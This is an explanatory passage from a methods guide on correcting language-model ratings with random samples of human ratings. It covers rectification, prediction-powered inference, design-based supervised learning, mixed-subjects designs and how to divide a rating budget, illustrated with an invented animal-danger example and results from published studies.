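Suppose a psychologist wants to know people's average danger rating for ten animals, on a scale from 1 to 7, but can afford human ratings of only four. The psychologist randomly selects the sheep, horse, fox and wild boar. The invented data below also include human ratings of the other six, which the psychologist would not have.

| Animal | Model | People | People minus model | In the sample |
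|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamster | 1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | |
| Sheep | 2 | 1.8 | −0.2 | yes |
| Cow | 3 | 2.8 | −0.2 | |
| Goose | 3 | 3.0 | 0.0 | |
| Horse | 3 | 2.7 | −0.3 | yes |
| Fox | 4 | 2.9 | −1.1 | yes |
| Wild boar | 5 | 4.2 | −0.8 | yes |
| Wolf | 6 | 4.9 | −1.1 | |
| Shark | 6 | 5.1 | −0.9 | |
| Tiger | 7 | 6.4 | −0.6 | |
| Average | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | |

The model's ratings average 4.0. In the sample, people's ratings are 0.6 lower than the model's on average, so the corrected average is 4.0 − 0.6 = 3.4. The true average is 3.5. The four human ratings alone average 2.9, because the sample happens to include none of the three most dangerous animals.

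The sample has to be random because the model's errors may differ between kinds of item. Here the model is accurate about tame animals but rates wild ones too high. If the psychologist had picked the hamster, sheep, cow and goose, the average gap would have been −0.05, and the correction would have lowered the average only to 3.95. A random sample can also give a wrong correction, but over many samples the errors cancel out. Words with published norms are not a random sample of the words without them, so old norms are a poor basis for correcting ratings of new words.

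Researchers can correct slopes in the same way, by adding the slope of the human-minus-model gap to the model's slope. In the earlier example of iconicity and age, the model's ratings had a false slope of −0.25 points per year. The gap had a slope of +0.25, so the corrected slope is zero, as in the human ratings.

### What each human rating is worth

The same calculation can be written another way. The model's average is 3.5 for the four sampled animals and 4.0 for all ten, which suggests that the sample was half a point too tame. Rectification raises the human average of 2.9 by that half point. The researcher can also make only part of this adjustment, or more than all of it, by choosing a weight, λ:

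corrected average = human average in the sample + λ × (model average for all items − model average in the sample)

A weight of 0 leaves out the model's ratings, and a weight of 1 gives the simple correction above. For any weight fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many samples. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that this holds even when the model is biased.

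The best weight is the one that leaves the least random error. With h for the human ratings, m for the model's and many more model ratings than human ones, it is Cov(h, m) / Var(m). The human sample then only has to estimate the part of the human ratings that the model can't predict, which is a share 1 − r² of their variance, where r is the correlation between the two sets of ratings. With n human-rated items, the estimate is therefore as precise as one from

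n / (1 − r²)

human-rated items without the model. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give the same formula for survey answers and call the result the effective sample size.

The table applies it to GPT-4's correlations with human ratings in Trott's two studies. The last column shows the value with a weight of 1, assuming that the model's ratings vary as much as people's. (The formula calls for ordinary correlations and these are rank correlations, so the results are approximate.)

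| What GPT-4 rated | r | Value of one human-rated item, best weight | Value with a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two words | 0.86 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Concreteness of a word in context | 0.80 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Arousal | 0.66 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Iconicity | 0.59 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Dominance | 0.39 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Combining model and human ratings saves more money where the model is more accurate. To match the precision of 1,000 human-rated items, a researcher would need human ratings for about 260 items for similarity but 848 for dominance. On Trott's assumptions about pay, human ratings of one item cost about ten cents, so the model would save about $74 on similarity and $15 on dominance. These savings are small, and the method is more useful when each human answer takes minutes or requires an expert.

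With a weight of 1, including the model's dominance ratings would make the estimate less precise than using the human ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a way to avoid this by choosing the weight from the data.

The best weight also corrects for a compressed scale. If a model's ratings span a third of the human range but are otherwise perfect, the best weight is 3, and the corrected average has almost no error. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) describes a version that keeps the weight between 0 and 1. With that limit, the corrected average in this example would be only as precise as an average of 2.25 times as many human ratings without the model.

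### Three related methods

Prediction-powered inference is the general form of rectification. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate valid confidence intervals for averages, quantiles such as the median, and regression coefficients. The method assumes nothing about the model's accuracy, but a more accurate model gives narrower intervals. The standard version assumes that the human-rated items and the rest are random draws from the same population, and that nobody used the human ratings to build the model.

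A researcher who fine-tunes a model on human ratings shouldn't reuse those ratings to correct for the model's errors. The model will look too accurate on words it was trained on, so the measured gap between its ratings and the human ones will be too small. Choosing a prompt by its agreement with the human ratings creates the same problem on a smaller scale. One solution is to train on half of the ratings and correct with the other half. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) proposes a method that uses every rating for both. The researcher divides the ratings into several parts, trains a model on all but one, measures the gap on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. In the paper's tests, this gave narrower confidence intervals than splitting the ratings in half.

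Design-based supervised learning suits a researcher who has the whole list of items from the start and decides which ones people will rate. The items don't all need the same chance of selection, as long as the researcher knows each one's chance, π. For example, a psychologist could sample rare words more heavily than common ones. Each item in the sample gets a corrected rating, given here in the form described in *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025):

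corrected rating = model rating + (human rating − model rating) / π

Items outside the sample keep the model's rating. In the animal example, each animal had a 0.4 chance of selection, so the fox's corrected rating is 4 − 1.1/0.4 = 1.25. The average of all ten corrected ratings is still 3.4, but 1.25 is further from people's rating of the fox (2.9) than the model's rating of 4. Corrected ratings are meant to be averaged or used as the outcome of a regression, and are unsuitable for publication as norms for individual words.

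*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced the method and tested it on 18 text classification tasks. Bias was low, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The paper limits the method to ratings used as outcomes, so the method would not correct a study like Mangiaterra and colleagues', in which familiarity ratings are used to predict response times.

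The mixed-subjects design applies prediction-powered inference to studies with participants. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) treat human answers as the gold standard and a model's predictions as extra observations that may or may not be informative. They combine the two to estimate, for example, how much a message changes people's attitudes. They also show how to calculate the number of human participants that a mixed sample is equivalent to, and how to choose the mix of human and simulated participants before the study begins. Both groups have to represent the same population.

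*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) objects that treating predictions as additional subjects yields an effect for a mixed population of people and simulations, when researchers want the effect on people. That is true of a study that simply pools human and model answers. Rectification instead adds the model's average prediction for the simulated participants and subtracts its average prediction for the real ones. The two terms cancel on average if both groups have the same make-up, but may not if, for instance, the simulated participants are younger.

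### Dividing a budget

In an experiment, the researcher also has to decide how many people to recruit, how many answers to simulate and which formula to use. Van Loon and Kanopka's (2026) *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* presents software that compares seven formulas using data from a pilot study.

Their advice depends on which answers the model has predicted. If it has predicted answers only for each participant's assigned condition, they recommend one weight for both conditions when the predictions are about equally good in each, and separate weights otherwise. If it has predicted every participant's answer in both conditions, they usually recommend using the difference between the two predictions. Someone who would answer high in one condition would often answer high in the other too, and subtracting removes this shared part.

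In their example, the budget is $5,000, each human answer costs $5 and each model prediction costs one cent. Spending the whole budget on people would pay for 1,000 participants and give a standard error of 0.0595. The software instead recommends using 970 people and spending the remaining $150 on two predictions for each of 7,500 simulated participants. This lowers the expected standard error to 0.0431, which would take about 1,900 people without the predictions.

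The example shows how the calculation works, but not how much a real model would save, because Van Loon and Kanopka created the predictions by adding random noise to shrunken copies of the answers. Their formulas imply a correlation between predictions and answers of about 0.77 in one condition and 0.64 in the other, and language models rarely predict individuals that well.

A model can rate 100,000 words for about $2, so researchers collecting word norms can have it rate every word and mainly need to decide how to divide the human ratings among dimensions. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) answer the equivalent question for surveys in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*. If all survey questions are equally important and cost the same, the number of human answers to each should be proportional to √A, where A is the variance that remains after the best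 use of the model's predictions.

Suppose a psychologist can afford human ratings of 1,000 items, split between similarity and dominance, and human ratings vary equally on both. A is then proportional to 1 − r², which is 0.26 for similarity and 0.85 for dominance. The items should be split in proportion to the square roots of these values, 0.51 and 0.92, so about 357 should go to similarity and 643 to dominance. The total squared error is about 8 per cent lower than with 500 items each.

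Nobody knows A for a new question until people have answered it, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan trained a program on earlier surveys to predict A from a question's wording. If the predicted A is wrong, the estimates are less precise but not biased. They tested the approach on the dataset behind Peng and colleagues' digital twins, with predictions from GPT-4o, and on a large political survey, with predictions from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Average squared error fell by 11.4 and 10.5 per cent, respectively, compared with asking the same number of people each question and ignoring the model. Rectification without the uneven split reduced it by only 3.6 and 1.5 per cent. The model's predictions did not help on 26 of 68 questions in the first dataset and 40 of 133 in the second, where the best weight on the model was zero.

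### How much human data real tests have saved

Other tests with real data have found modest savings. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects*, the combined data were equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 per cent. The same paper cites a test by Krsteski and colleagues on two large surveys, which found gains of up to 14 per cent.

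Wei and Zhu studied 83 questions about health and opinions from two American surveys, using census data on more than three million people. Given facts such as a person's age, education and income, conventional statistical models trained on survey answers raised the effective sample size for averages by 7 to 12 per cent. The best language models raised it by less than 3 per cent, which by the formula implies a correlation of only about 0.17. They did better on some questions, such as people's ratings of their own health, where GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated with the answers at 0.44, about as well as those of a conventional model trained on 1,000 people. A language model may therefore be useful for a question that nobody has answered yet.

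In a trial of software for teaching algebra, described in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), using a language model's predictions lowered the standard error from 0.0733 to 0.0722, about the same reduction as enrolling 3 per cent more students. The predictions added little because the researchers already had each student's score on an earlier test.

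These gains are far below the 3.8-fold gain for word similarity because the studies predicted individual people's answers rather than average ratings. A model's output can correlate at 0.8 with average ratings across words but at only 0.2 with individual answers across people. The formula therefore predicts much larger gains for norming studies, but none of these tests checked that prediction on word norms.

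Wei and Zhu found that model ratings usually improved precision less for regression coefficients than for averages. For example, a model's iconicity ratings may reflect that children learn "dog" before "justice", but not which of two early words is more iconic. Those ratings may correlate well with people's overall and still add little precision to the slope for the age at which words are learned. Model ratings make a slope more precise when they predict differences in human ratings that the predictor leaves unexplained.

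### Checking is weaker than correcting

Many researchers have people rate a sample of items, find that the model's ratings correlate highly with theirs, and then use the model's ratings uncorrected. This is weaker than rectification. In the animal example, the model's ratings correlate with people's at 0.98, but their average is half a point too high. If the model rated 10,000 items with errors like these, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average would be narrow, from about 3.96 to 4.04, and would exclude the true value of 3.5. If the sample was random, the researchers already have the human ratings they need to correct the average.

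The error can be large even when the model is usually right. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90 per cent of items correctly. Using the labels without correction biased a regression estimate by about 30 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

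Conde and colleagues seem to give the opposite advice. They write that if the correlation between model and human ratings is high, "there is no need to collect further human data". Their example is the concreteness of German words, where a model's ratings correlated above 0.85 with human ratings of several thousand words. They see little point in having people rate the more than one million remaining German words.

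They are right that nobody should pay people to rate a million words. If a psychologist needs a rough concreteness rating for a rare word, the model's is probably good enough, and rectification would not improve it much, since it corrects averages and slopes rather than individual ratings. But the advice doesn't hold for a study that draws conclusions from the ratings. By the formula in the previous section, model ratings that correlate at 0.85 with human ratings could still show a false difference of up to 1.24 standard deviations between two groups of words. A high correlation also makes further human ratings more useful. At 0.85, each human-rated word can add as much precision as 3.6 would without the model's ratings.

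The German words without human ratings are probably rarer than those with them, so the model's errors on the new words may differ from its errors on the old sample. A psychologist could have people rate a random 300 of the new words. With ten to fifteen raters per word and 1,000 ratings an hour, this would take three to four and a half hours of paid time. If the correlation is still 0.85, the corrected average would have a standard error of about 0.03 standard deviations of the human ratings.

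Elsewhere in the guide, Conde and colleagues more cautiously recommend checking a model against about 1,000 human-rated items. They also accept a smaller set if researchers choose the items carefully to cover the whole range. Such a hand-picked set works for estimating a correlation but not for rectification, because each item's chance of being selected is unknown.

### What correction cannot do

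Rectification makes an estimate more precise for the population that the human raters represent. If the raters are all students, the corrected average estimates what students think, even if the prompt asked the model to answer as a pensioner. The students' ratings also can't show how much pensioners disagree with one another. Wei and Zhu say that the method doesn't justify extending results to another population or correct for people who refuse to take part.

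Researchers can relax this limit somewhat if they know how their raters differ from the population they want to study. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a method by Guerdan and colleagues that reweights the human sample and models the answers. The method remains valid if either the weights or the model of the answers is correct. But reweighting needs at least some raters from each relevant group.

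The same limit applies to items, so a psychologist who adds a new kind of item to a study, such as slang, has to have people rate a sample of those items too.

The correction also depends on the quality and number of the human ratings. If some raters secretly copied their answers from a chatbot, the gap between people and the model will look too small, and the researcher will correct too little. If the sample of human ratings is very small, the estimate of the average gap is unreliable, and so are the usual confidence intervals. Once researchers have enough human ratings to measure the gap well, they may be able to answer the question precisely enough without the model.
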